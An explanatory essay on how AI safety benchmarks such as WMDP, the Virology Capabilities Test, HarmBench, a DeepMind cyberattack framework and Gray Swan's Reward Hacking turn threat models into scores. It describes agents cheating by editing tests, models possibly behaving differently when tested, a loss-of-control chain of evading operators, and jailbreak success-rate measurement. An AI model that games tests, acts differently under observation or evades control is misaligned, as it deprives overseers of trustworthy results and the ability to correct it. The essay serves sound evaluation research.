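# How benchmarks turn AI threat models into scores, and what the scores leave out

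## Threat models, benchmarks and risk

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, with what access and resources, by what route, and to whom. Computer security engineers write threat models to work out what they have to defend, and AI developers and governments now do the same for AI systems. The source of harm may be a person misusing a system, or the system itself acting against its operator's wishes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with set test conditions, a scoring rule and a way of combining the results into a score. Computer scientists have long used benchmarks to compare systems' speed or accuracy, and they now also use them to look for danger. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 such safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*

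Benchmark designers turn a threat model, which is described in words, into a numerical score by choosing what to ask, how to mark the answers and how to add up the marks. Each choice makes AI systems easier to compare but leaves out some of the original description.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model might describe a novice who asks a chatbot for help making a dangerous virus. The actor is one person with no training in virology. Their access is an ordinary account on a public chatbot, so they can type whatever they like but cannot retrain the model or switch off its safeguards. Their resources are some months of free time and a modest budget. The route is the chatbot's answers, which might explain a step or correct a mistake that would otherwise have stopped the work. The target is the general public, and the harm is an outbreak.

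Changing one entry in a threat model changes the threat. A trained virologist already knows most of what a chatbot could explain, so the same answers help less. A novice who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters anyone may copy) can retrain it, and refusals that work well on a public website may then offer very little protection.

Security researchers break threat models down in slightly different ways. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add the order of play, which covers whether the defender must commit to a defence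 before the attacker moves and whether the attacker can try again. Both are true in the virus example, because the developer releases the chatbot with its safeguards already in place, and a novice who gets a refusal can rephrase the question.

### What a benchmark contains

A benchmark has four parts. The tasks might be several hundred written questions about laboratory virology. The test conditions are the version of the model tested, the instructions and tools it gets, and the number of attempts it is allowed. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful or successful. The combining rule turns the verdicts into one score, most simply the percentage of questions the model got right.

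Some entries in the threat model correspond clearly to parts of a benchmark. The route becomes the tasks, access and resources become the test conditions, and the harm shapes what the judge looks for. The actor and the target usually have no counterpart. A virology exam, for example, includes neither a novice attacker nor any victims.

Evaluators run three kinds of test, and the virus example needs all of them.

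- A **capability test** measures what a model can do when it tries. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, belongs here.
- A **propensity test** measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might check whether the chatbot volunteers dangerous detail to a student who asked something harmless. Propensity matters most when the AI system is itself the actor.
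- A **safeguard test** measures how well mitigations hold when someone seeks harmful help. A mitigation is any measure meant to lower risk, such as refusal training, a filter or the removal of knowledge from a model. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, serves this purpose.

Confusing capability tests with safeguard tests leads people to misread scores. A model that refuses every virology question gets zero on a capability test and full marks on a safeguard test, but the zero isn't evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Institutions have begun to separate the two kinds of test in their written guidance. For example, the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing because such testing involves deliberately probing for weaknesses.

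A higher capability score can also mean lower safety. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than the much older GPT-2 and may be less safe as a result, since GPT-2 could not have produced a weapon design.

### Risk

People often use "risk" loosely for any of this. The definition that safety engineers tend to cite comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who were writing with nuclear reactors in mind. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

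R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Kaplan and Garrick reject the popular formula for risk, "probability times consequence". Suppose one scenario has a one in ten chance of killing ten people, and another has a one in a million chance of killing a million. Both come to one expected death, though hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. They add that one curve is not enough either, because the analyst is unsure where it lies, so a full account needs a family of curves. They also end the list of scenarios with a row for "other", meaning every scenario nobody has thought of, and insist that the analyst give this row a probability too.

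Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as a source of danger, while risk includes the chance that the danger causes damage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is a far greater risk than crossing it on the *Queen Elizabeth*. They write risk symbolically as hazard divided by safeguards. A virology exam for chatbots measures part of the hazard and a refusal test measures one safeguard, so neither measures the risk.

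The other distinction is between frequency, the outcome of repeated trials, and probability, a degree of belief that can apply to an event that has never happened. Benchmark scores are frequencies. Using them to estimate the probability that a novice somewhere will cause an outbreak next year requires further assumptions, no matter how many questions the benchmark includes.

### Uplift

For misuse, the most important of those assumptions concerns uplift, which is how much AI access raises a person's or group's chance of success compared with the tools they already had. As a hypothetical example, if two in a hundred determined novices would succeed using textbooks and search engines, and three in a hundred would succeed with a chatbot as well, the uplift is one percentage point, or a factor of 1.5. A model could answer nearly every question in a virology exam and provide no uplift if the textbooks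 already contain the answers and the hard part is something the exam doesn't test.

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning yet. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that leading organisations contradict one another. RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI institute applies the term to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. Anthropic has a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gives no method for measuring uplift. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

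The baseline for measuring uplift matters as much as the definition. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), evaluators randomly assigned people to use one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures uplift over an older model, and uplift over no AI would probably be larger. A common standard may be coming, since NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to public comment in November (its recent drafts use "SI" to mean AI).

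### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. The "construct" is something nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability or dangerousness. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert requires much more evidence than concluding that it can also do textbook linear algebra. Validity therefore has to be judged for each claim based on a score, and a benchmark that fails to support an ambitious claim may still support a modest one.

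A measure can go wrong by covering too little of what it is meant to measure, which Kelly and colleagues call construct underrepresentation, or by letting in something irrelevant, which they call construct-irrelevant variance. A written virology exam has the first problem if the novice's real obstacle is manual skill, and the second if the judge gives marks for fluent, confident prose. Even a precisely defined test can be invalid. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a test that defines unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that rule without error, but the results would have nothing to do with safety. Real benchmarks are less extreme, but NIST has complained that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", so readers can't check whether the measurements are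 valid.

### The case for numbers

Suppose a developer is considering two mitigations for the virus threat, a filter on virology questions and a round of refusal training. A written threat model can explain why either might help, but it cannot show which works better, or whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's behind the same filter.

Kaplan and Garrick argue for quantifying risk from the premise that nobody can avoid risk altogether, only choose between risks. Choosing rationally, they say, means weighing risks against costs and benefits on a common scale. Paté-Cornell (2025), in a paper on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, observes that qualitative assessments generally end up describing a risk as "small" or as bigger than some other risk. Two experts can agree on the adjective but have in mind probabilities that differ a hundredfold.

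AI evaluators routinely use attack success rates to decide whether one system is more vulnerable than another and whether a mitigation helped, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, who also give the threat model a formal, probabilistic definition. An attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain harmful behaviour that a judge counts as successful. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) recommends automated benchmarks particularly where time, expertise or resources are short, but says they cannot meet every objective. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help US agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

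The argument is good but incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick were defending numbers for probability and damage. A benchmark score is neither, so their case for quantifying risk applies to benchmarks only to the extent that someone can connect the score to the triplets.

### An early precedent: adversarial images

Machine learning researchers had turned threat models into scores once before, with image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that a tiny change to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a neural network mislabel it. Many researchers treated this as a security problem and set out to build defences. To compare them, they needed a threat model they could compute with.

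Researchers settled on a threat model in which the attacker may change an ordinary image, but only within a fixed distance of the original. In the most common version, no colour value of any pixel may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. In symbols, the attacker picks a change δ with no entry larger than ε = 8/255 in absolute value. Researchers also assume that the attacker knows the classifier completely. The score is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under every allowed change.

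Nobody can compute that share exactly for a large network, so researchers run the best attacks they have and count the images on which every attack fails. The resulting figure is an upper bound, and weak attacks make a defence look more robust than it is. Such overestimates were common. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later work had shown to be less robust than first reported.

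Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) responded with a standard test, *RobustBench*. They ran the same four attacks on every submitted defence, using each attack only on the images that the previous ones had failed to break, and invited outsiders to try attacks tailored to a particular defence. They also barred some types of defence, including classifiers with random components, because these tend to confuse standard attacks without making the model much more robust. In an early version of the public ranking, the leading defence had a robust accuracy of 66.56% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and the runner-up had 65.87%, a difference too small for a verbal description to convey. However, *VanillaBench* (2026), which calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, notes that the ranking lists no undefended models, so readers cannot see from it how much accuracy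 on unaltered images the defences give up.

Two years before RobustBench appeared, Gilmer and colleagues objected more fundamentally that real attackers are not bound by the pixel limit. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an undetectable change to a given image, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers build their images from scratch. The literature's favourite example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The pixel limit is also a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change.

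Croce and colleagues accept part of this. They call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient", and they point to uses outside security, such as making models easier to interpret. For security, even "necessary" is open to doubt. A self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway, and Gilmer and colleagues saw no clear benefit in a classifier that resists invisible tampering but reads ordinary signs less well. The ranking still measured something real, and did so more reliably than earlier papers had. But researchers had based its attacker on what they could compute, and although the objection was published first, it did not change the rules of the most popular benchmark.

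### From threat model to decision

With chatbots, the threat is broader and turning it into a score takes more steps. In the example of the novice and the virus, the steps are roughly as follows, and a mistake at any step affects the ones after it.

1. Test designers pick tasks out of the scenario, so that months of work become a list of questions or requests.
2. A judge marks the model's answers, and a combining rule merges the marks into a score.
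3. Testers fix the conditions, including how hard they work to bring out the model's full ability, and have to consider whether the model behaves differently under test.
4. The developer compares scores with and without a mitigation.
5. Someone estimates how far those scores could move by chance, and whether the test is large enough to catch a failure that turns up once in 100,000 requests.
6. Analysts add what a pass rate lacks: how bad each failure would be, how often people make such requests, and which scenarios nobody tested.
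7. Studies with human participants check whether a model that scores higher makes novices more successful.
8. A risk model, an explicit calculation that links capabilities to the likelihood and size of harm, turns this evidence into an estimate.
9. A developer or a regulator decides whether to release the model, and with which safeguards.

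## Turning a threat scenario into test tasks

Test designers who start from a threat scenario usually write it down, split it into the steps an attacker would have to complete, work out which steps now stop most attackers, and choose something testable to stand in for each one.

For the novice and the virus, the steps might be choosing a virus, obtaining it or the materials to make it, growing it, checking that it works, and releasing it without getting caught. Some of these are much harder than others. Anyone can look up which viruses are dangerous in an encyclopedia, so help with that step provides no uplift. But if most novices would give up because their cell cultures keep dying and they can't tell why, a model that can diagnose the problem might help them a great deal. Security researchers call the hard steps bottlenecks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities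 of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) defines a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker and gives the defender a better opportunity to disrupt the attack.

Benchmark designers use stand-ins for the steps in a threat scenario because the real steps are dangerous, illegal or slow. For example, they cannot ask volunteers to make a pandemic virus to test whether a chatbot helps. The stand-in may be an exam question, a written request, a hacking puzzle or an ordinary computer task, and each leaves out different parts of the scenario.

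### Weapons knowledge as exam questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) uses four-option multiple-choice questions. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) began with written threat models for biology, computer security and chemistry, then had academics and technical consultants write questions that an attacker might run into along the way.

Their biological threat model starts with "ideation", meaning planning the attack, goes through a loop of designing, building, testing and learning from the results, and ends with release. Questions about past weapons programmes cover ideation, questions about protocols for reconstructing viruses cover building, and questions about laboratory measurements cover testing and learning. Release is thinly covered. For that stage, the designers relied on the historical questions and deliberately added nothing about pandemic viruses,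 because they considered that information too sensitive.

Bottleneck reasoning concentrated the computer security questions on one stage of an attack. Li and colleagues divide a cyberattack into reconnaissance, weaponisation (finding a flaw in the target and writing code to exploit it), exploitation and post-exploitation. They judged that weaponisation is often the hardest stage, because finding a flaw in a valuable target can take years, while much less skilled people can use an exploit once someone has packaged it. Of the 2,225 computer security questions, 1,455 concern weaponisation and only 21 concern reconnaissance.

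A public list of questions about how to build weapons would itself help people build weapons. Li and colleagues got around this by sorting knowledge into three levels of hazard and writing questions only for the middle one. In biology, the bottom level is textbook material such as what mitochondria do, the top level is a recipe for smallpox, and the middle level is expert virology. They looked for middle-level knowledge with one of three relationships to the dangerous kind:

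- A **precursor** comes before it. Research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses.
- A **neighbour** lies close to it. In chemistry, questions about synthesis and procurement range from harmless to very sensitive, so the designers wrote questions near the boundary.
- A **component** is one part of it. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way of infecting its target, and a question can deal with one of these alone.

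Experts then flagged questions they thought too sensitive, and the designers removed them. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for the same problem, and lawyers assessed the whole set against US export controls.

At release, WMDP had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* gives 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions for that version, which leaves 1,987 on computer security. Scores reported for "WMDP" may therefore come from different sets of questions.

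Li and colleagues also checked whether models score similarly on the mild questions and the sensitive ones. They had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, got similar scores on the private and public questions, both before and after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from the models. This is decent evidence that less dangerous facts can stand in for more dangerous ones, at least in models of that size. But both sets are multiple-choice, so comparing them doesn't show whether knowing facts can stand in for making a weapon.

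The designers argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. It may also have memorised the answers, since many biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in its training data. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the biology questions, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

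### Closer to the laboratory bench

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) targets a narrower bottleneck, working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, published it with the Center for AI Safety in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions, many of which were inspired by obscure practical problems in their own experiments. Many questions include a picture. The test partly covers tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up by working in a laboratory and seldom write down.

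Like WMDP, the VCT avoids the most dangerous material. SecureBio says the test covers virology methods that could be used for good or harm, and excludes general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous. The marking is stricter than WMDP's because a model has to select every correct answer to a question, so guessing earns much less.

The original VCT study, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* (2025), found that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions that each expert had answered. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the VCT's text-only questions had risen more than fourfold.

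Newer models have surpassed those results. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The best score has risen by only about ten points since o3, but the best models already outscore every expert tested, so ranking them against experts can no longer show improvement.

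None of this involves handling a virus, though SecureBio's ABC-Bench comes somewhat closer. Its three tasks, which SecureBio maps to steps on a possible pathway to harm, are designing DNA fragments, getting them past the screening that DNA suppliers use, and assembling them with a laboratory robot. Models do all three entirely on a computer. To see whether the robot results carried over to a real robot, SecureBio ran an extra experiment, described in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*. A human assistant gave the model the kit instructions, the locations of the reagents and live webcam photographs of the robot's deck, so even in this more realistic version a person did some of the work that a novice would have to do alone.

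### Misuse as a list of requests

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) bases its tasks on AI companies' usage policies rather than on attack chains. The researchers used GPT-4 to summarise the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Guided by that summary, they wrote 510 harmful "behaviours", each something a person might ask a model to do. The threat model is a person with bad intentions who asks a public model for help.

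They sorted the behaviours in two ways. By subject, there are seven categories:

- cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion
- chemical and biological weapons, and drugs
- copyright violations
- misinformation and disinformation
- harassment and bullying
- other illegal activities
- general harm

The requests take four forms: 200 are standard, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 are "contextual" and come with a passage of background material, and 110 come with an image. The seven subjects roughly match the topics regulators were discussing at the time and the subjects of high-profile lawsuits against AI companies.

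Mazeika and colleagues applied three selection rules. One required each behaviour to break laws or norms in a way that most reasonable people wouldn't want from a public model. Another required a good share of the list to offer something a search engine could not. Instructions for making cocaine fail this second test because academic papers describe the synthesis, but it is passed by a request to compare several published methods and pick the one easiest to carry out at home undetected. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for 20 behaviours sampled from each of three lists. The searches succeeded for 55% and 50% of the behaviours in two older collections and for none of HarmBench's contextual requests. This is a rough measure of uplift over a search engine, based on one person's searches and a small sample.

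The remaining rule excludes requests that many people make for good reasons. The designers' example is a question about inserting custom DNA into a virus, which students and researchers ask far more often than attackers do. The rule makes sense for a refusal test, since a developer wouldn't want a model to refuse such questions. But it also removes the questions a careful attacker would prefer, because someone who splits a project into innocent-looking pieces never has to make a request like those on the list.

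HarmBench also counts an attempt as a success. If a model writes a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types) and the code doesn't run, HarmBench still counts it as a success, in order to measure the model's safeguards separately from its abilities. A high attack success rate therefore means that the model often attempts harmful requests, though its output may be useless to the attacker.

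### Attack chains and the attacker's costs

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed the four stages more fully than the designers of the other benchmarks. They started with databases of past incidents and more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. From these they chose seven types of attack that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (both attacks on websites), and attacks through previously unknown flaws.

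Rodriguez and colleagues then mapped these attacks onto the "cyberattack chain", a seven-stage model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. An attacker studies the target, prepares a weapon, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs software, establishes remote control and finally carries out the attack's goal. To find the bottlenecks, they used records of how real breaches unfolded and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases.

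Advanced attacks have mostly been limited to well-funded groups because some stages take so much time and expertise. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could make those stages much quicker and easier. Suppose an attack takes 20 working days: one to study the target, 15 to write the exploit and four for everything else. A model that could study the target instantly would save the attacker 5% of the time, while a model that halved the time needed to write the exploit would save 37.5%. The second model might well get the lower score on a benchmark that gives every stage equal weight.

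Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. They suggest measuring how long the model takes compared with a person, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets.

The test they actually ran was more modest, with 50 "capture the flag" challenges in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they tested in 2025, had 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50. It did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with 6.25%. Estimating an attacker's savings from these rates still takes judgement. None of the challenge types they describe includes a person to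 deceive, even though phishing, the first attack on their list, depends on deceiving someone.

That result is long out of date as a measure of what AI can do. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives more recent figures from the UK AI Security Institute. On the hardest challenges, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had 68.6%. The institute used different challenges, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier result. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a security company founder whose AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. The framework remains more useful than the challenges because analysts can put harder tasks at the same bottlenecks.

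### Loss of control as cheating

In the cases so far, a person does the harm and the model helps. When the threat is an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, the benchmark designer has no human attacker to study and no record of past catastrophes to break into steps.

The security company Gray Swan uses cheating as a stand-in for loss of control. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists loss of control as one of four catastrophic risks and includes under it a benchmark called Reward Hacking. The benchmark gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats to complete the task, averaged over the scenarios. In a typical case of such cheating, though not necessarily one of Gray Swan's, an agent that has to repair a program instead edits the tests so that the broken program passes.

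In the results available in December 2026, which cover 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation, cheated more than twice as often, in 18.6%.

How much this reveals about loss of control depends on a chain of steps that nobody has observed from end to end. To escape control, an AI system would presumably have to pursue something its operators don't want, find an opportunity, break its instructions to take it, and avoid being stopped. Cheating on an ordinary task resembles the third step. But a model with no wider aim might cheat simply because its training rewarded passing tests by any means, and a model with a wider aim might behave perfectly on small tasks, particularly if it suspected a test. The benchmark gives much better support to a more modest claim, that people who give work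 to a model that cheats in 18.6% of runs should check the results before trusting them.

### The parts with no test

The table compares each threat model with its test tasks.

| Benchmark | Threat model | Test tasks | No test for |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | An attacker uses a model's knowledge to build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon | Multiple-choice questions on facts close to the dangerous ones | Whether anyone wants to attack; possession of materials and equipment; laboratory skill; police, suppliers and regulators |
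| Virology Capabilities Test | Someone working with a virus gets expert help when an experiment fails | 322 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, many with pictures | The user's intent; samples and reagents; the ability to carry out the advice by hand; safety inspectors and DNA screening |
| HarmBench | A malicious person asks a public model for help | 510 harmful requests, with an attempt counting as success | Whether the person is serious; whether the answer works; the means and skill to use it; account bans and investigations |
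| DeepMind's attack-chain framework | Criminals or state hackers use AI to make expensive stages of an attack cheap | 50 hacking challenges aimed at bottleneck stages | The choice of victim; money and servers; skill in deceiving people; security staff who investigate and adapt (some challenges do include automated detection) |
| Gray Swan's Reward Hacking | An AI agent acts against its operators' wishes and they lose control of it | Ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios where the agent may cheat | Any lasting aim behind the cheating; access to money and computers; the ability to do large-scale harm; operators who notice and shut it down |

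Some of these gaps are unavoidable. No test of a model could measure how many people want to release a virus, so analysts have to get that from sources such as police records or intelligence agencies. Test designers could do more to cover hands-on skill and defenders' responses. Researchers can study hands-on skill by putting novices in a laboratory, and DeepMind's evasion challenges begin to address defenders' responses.

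### Why passing each step is not completing the chain

Suppose an attack has *n* steps, and let *pᵢ* be the chance of completing step *i* when all the earlier steps have gone well. The chance of completing the whole attack is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

With five steps and a 90% chance at each, P, the chance of completing every step, is about 59%. If a novice also has to complete a sixth step that no benchmark covers, such as growing the virus by hand, and has a 5% chance of doing so, P falls to about 3%. The five high scores are still correct, but P now depends mostly on the step they leave out.

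Benchmarks measure how often a model completes a step from a starting point that the tester has prepared, with every earlier step done correctly, so they don't measure *pᵢ* either. A real attacker starts from whatever the previous step produced, including any unnoticed mistakes. Separate scores also don't show whether the steps fail on the same attempts. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain could succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They argue that AI companies currently treat capabilities in isolation and ignore both the interactions between them and the precise path to harm.

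There is some evidence that these problems matter in practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash often made small errors in its commands, which did the most damage in tasks with several steps. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* describes a much stronger model as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so a high score for finding flaws would overstate the model's value to an attacker. SecureBio saw something similar in biology, where a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards set a new high score at evading DNA screening. It did so by reliably identifying a known method that gets past one commercial screening algorithm, but SecureBio noted that the method would be inconvenient for a malicious person to carry out.

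Step scores can also understate the danger. An attacker can often try again, and a step that works half the time will work at least once in four independent attempts about 94% of the time. Attackers can also do some steps themselves, hire someone, or switch to an easier route that the test's designers never considered. But a failed attempt may use up scarce materials or alert the defender, which makes another attempt harder. Without knowing which of these applies, nobody can tell whether a set of step scores overstates or understates the danger.

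### Why designers settle for narrow stand-ins

Designers know most of this, and they defend narrow tests largely on practical grounds, because such tests are cheap to run, give repeatable results and are safe to publish. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, but a computer can mark it, so testing another model costs very little. By comparison, three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours talking to versions of GPT-5.5 to form a qualitative judgement of that one model. Murray and colleagues also rely on repeatability when they link benchmark scores to estimates of harm, because the link is useful only if a given score means the same thing from one model to the next.

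Li and colleagues also argue that tests that follow a single attack from beginning to end cover only a few routes, so a model that fails them could still be dangerous along others. A broad set of questions touches on many routes. At the time, developers also kept most of their dangerous-capability tests private, so outside researchers had nothing to work on. A public test lets anyone try to reduce the hazard and compare results.

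The WMDP paper also answers the objection that knowledge isn't the real bottleneck for biological weapons because equipment and materials are harder to get. It argues first that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to obtain. It adds that knowledge can remove a material bottleneck, as when someone knows the weaknesses of DNA screening, and that knowledge of a more dangerous pathogen raises the expected damage even if every other obstacle remains. The point about DNA screening is the most persuasive, because it identifies a specific way in which information substitutes for access. But it justifies testing that particular kind of knowledge, and WMDP has only 152 questions in its "expanding access" category, compared with 345 on viral vector research.

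Li and colleagues suggest that a WMDP score above some threshold could trigger more thorough testing, such as an assessment by biosecurity experts. This is a sensible use of a cheap test, as long as some models fall below the threshold. But GPT-4 already scored above 80% on the biology questions in 2024, so a threshold low enough to be cautious would now send nearly every leading model for further testing.

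Public questions can end up in training data. For this reason, Rodriguez and colleagues used unpublished challenges, and Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private. SecureBio and its partners give the VCT questions only to organisations that request them and have a record of relevant work. Outsiders can read every WMDP question and judge how well it stands in for the threat, but they have to rely largely on Gray Swan's own description of its 25 scenarios.

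## Scoring answers and combining them into one number

A multiple-choice test such as WMDP is easy to score because every question has a right answer. Replies to harmful requests are harder to score because there is no answer key. When a reply starts as a refusal and drifts into an explanation, two sensible people can disagree about whether the model misbehaved. A model that refuses a request once may also comply on the fortieth try.

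### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues begin by asking what quantity an attack success rate estimates, which is unclear for most published rates. They study "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to comply with requests it is supposed to refuse. Their threat model has three parts, written (s, D, C).

- **s** is the success criterion, a rule that takes a request and a response and returns 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. It represents the verdict of an ideal judge, such as an expert applying a written policy without error.
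- **D** is a distribution of harmful goals. It covers which requests matter and how common each one is.
- **C** is the set of conditions, including the attacker's resources and information and the limits on what they can try.

For the novice and the virus, s might be "the answer would get a beginner past a failed laboratory step". D would be the questions that such beginners really ask, and C would be an ordinary account and a few months of free time. Together these define an attack success probability, α. In the simplest case, with one attempt per request, it is

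α = Pr[s(response, request) = 1], for a request drawn from D under conditions C

Nobody can observe α, because that would require an ideal judge and access to D. Evaluators instead use a real judge, J, which is often another language model, and write a list of requests that they hope is representative of D. The published rate is an estimate of α, much as an opinion poll is an estimate of an election result. Changing s, D or C changes α itself.

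Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial. To call the new treatment better, the researchers have to generalise to other patients and argue that three-year survival is the right measure, rather than, say, side effects or cost. If they had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, nobody would accept the result, however many patients they had enrolled.

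Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing jailbreak success rates, such as 0.65 for one jailbreak and 0.40 for another. **Conceptual coherence** means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival, for example, don't meet this requirement. **Measurement validity** means that each rate accurately measures its own underlying probability. Confidence intervals don't show whether either requirement is met, because they account only for sampling error.

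These requirements apply to people who want to compare numbers. A tester who just wants to show that a weakness exists needs only one convincing transcript.

The list of requests can violate the second requirement before any model has answered. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 "harmful" prompts that other researchers had written from AI companies' usage policies. One prompt in the adult-content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that, of the ten prompts about political activities, OpenAI's policy at the time clearly prohibited answering one and plainly allowed answering two, and that the other seven were borderline. A model that answered all ten would get a terrible score, even from a perfect judge of compliance, although only one answer would clearly violate the policy.

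### Counting attempts

Most published attack success rates are shares of goals, though the name suggests shares of attacks. If a tester sends the same request 50 times and gets one harmful answer, many studies record one success out of one. The rate therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the tester makes. If a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

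1 − (1 − p)^K

Two hypothetical models have the same average probability, 0.02, of giving a harmful answer on a single attempt. The first has a probability of 0.02 for every request. The second has a probability of 0.04 for half the requests and zero for the other half.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 0.02 | Half at 0.04, half at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.8% |
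| 50 | 63.6% | 43.5% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 50.0% |

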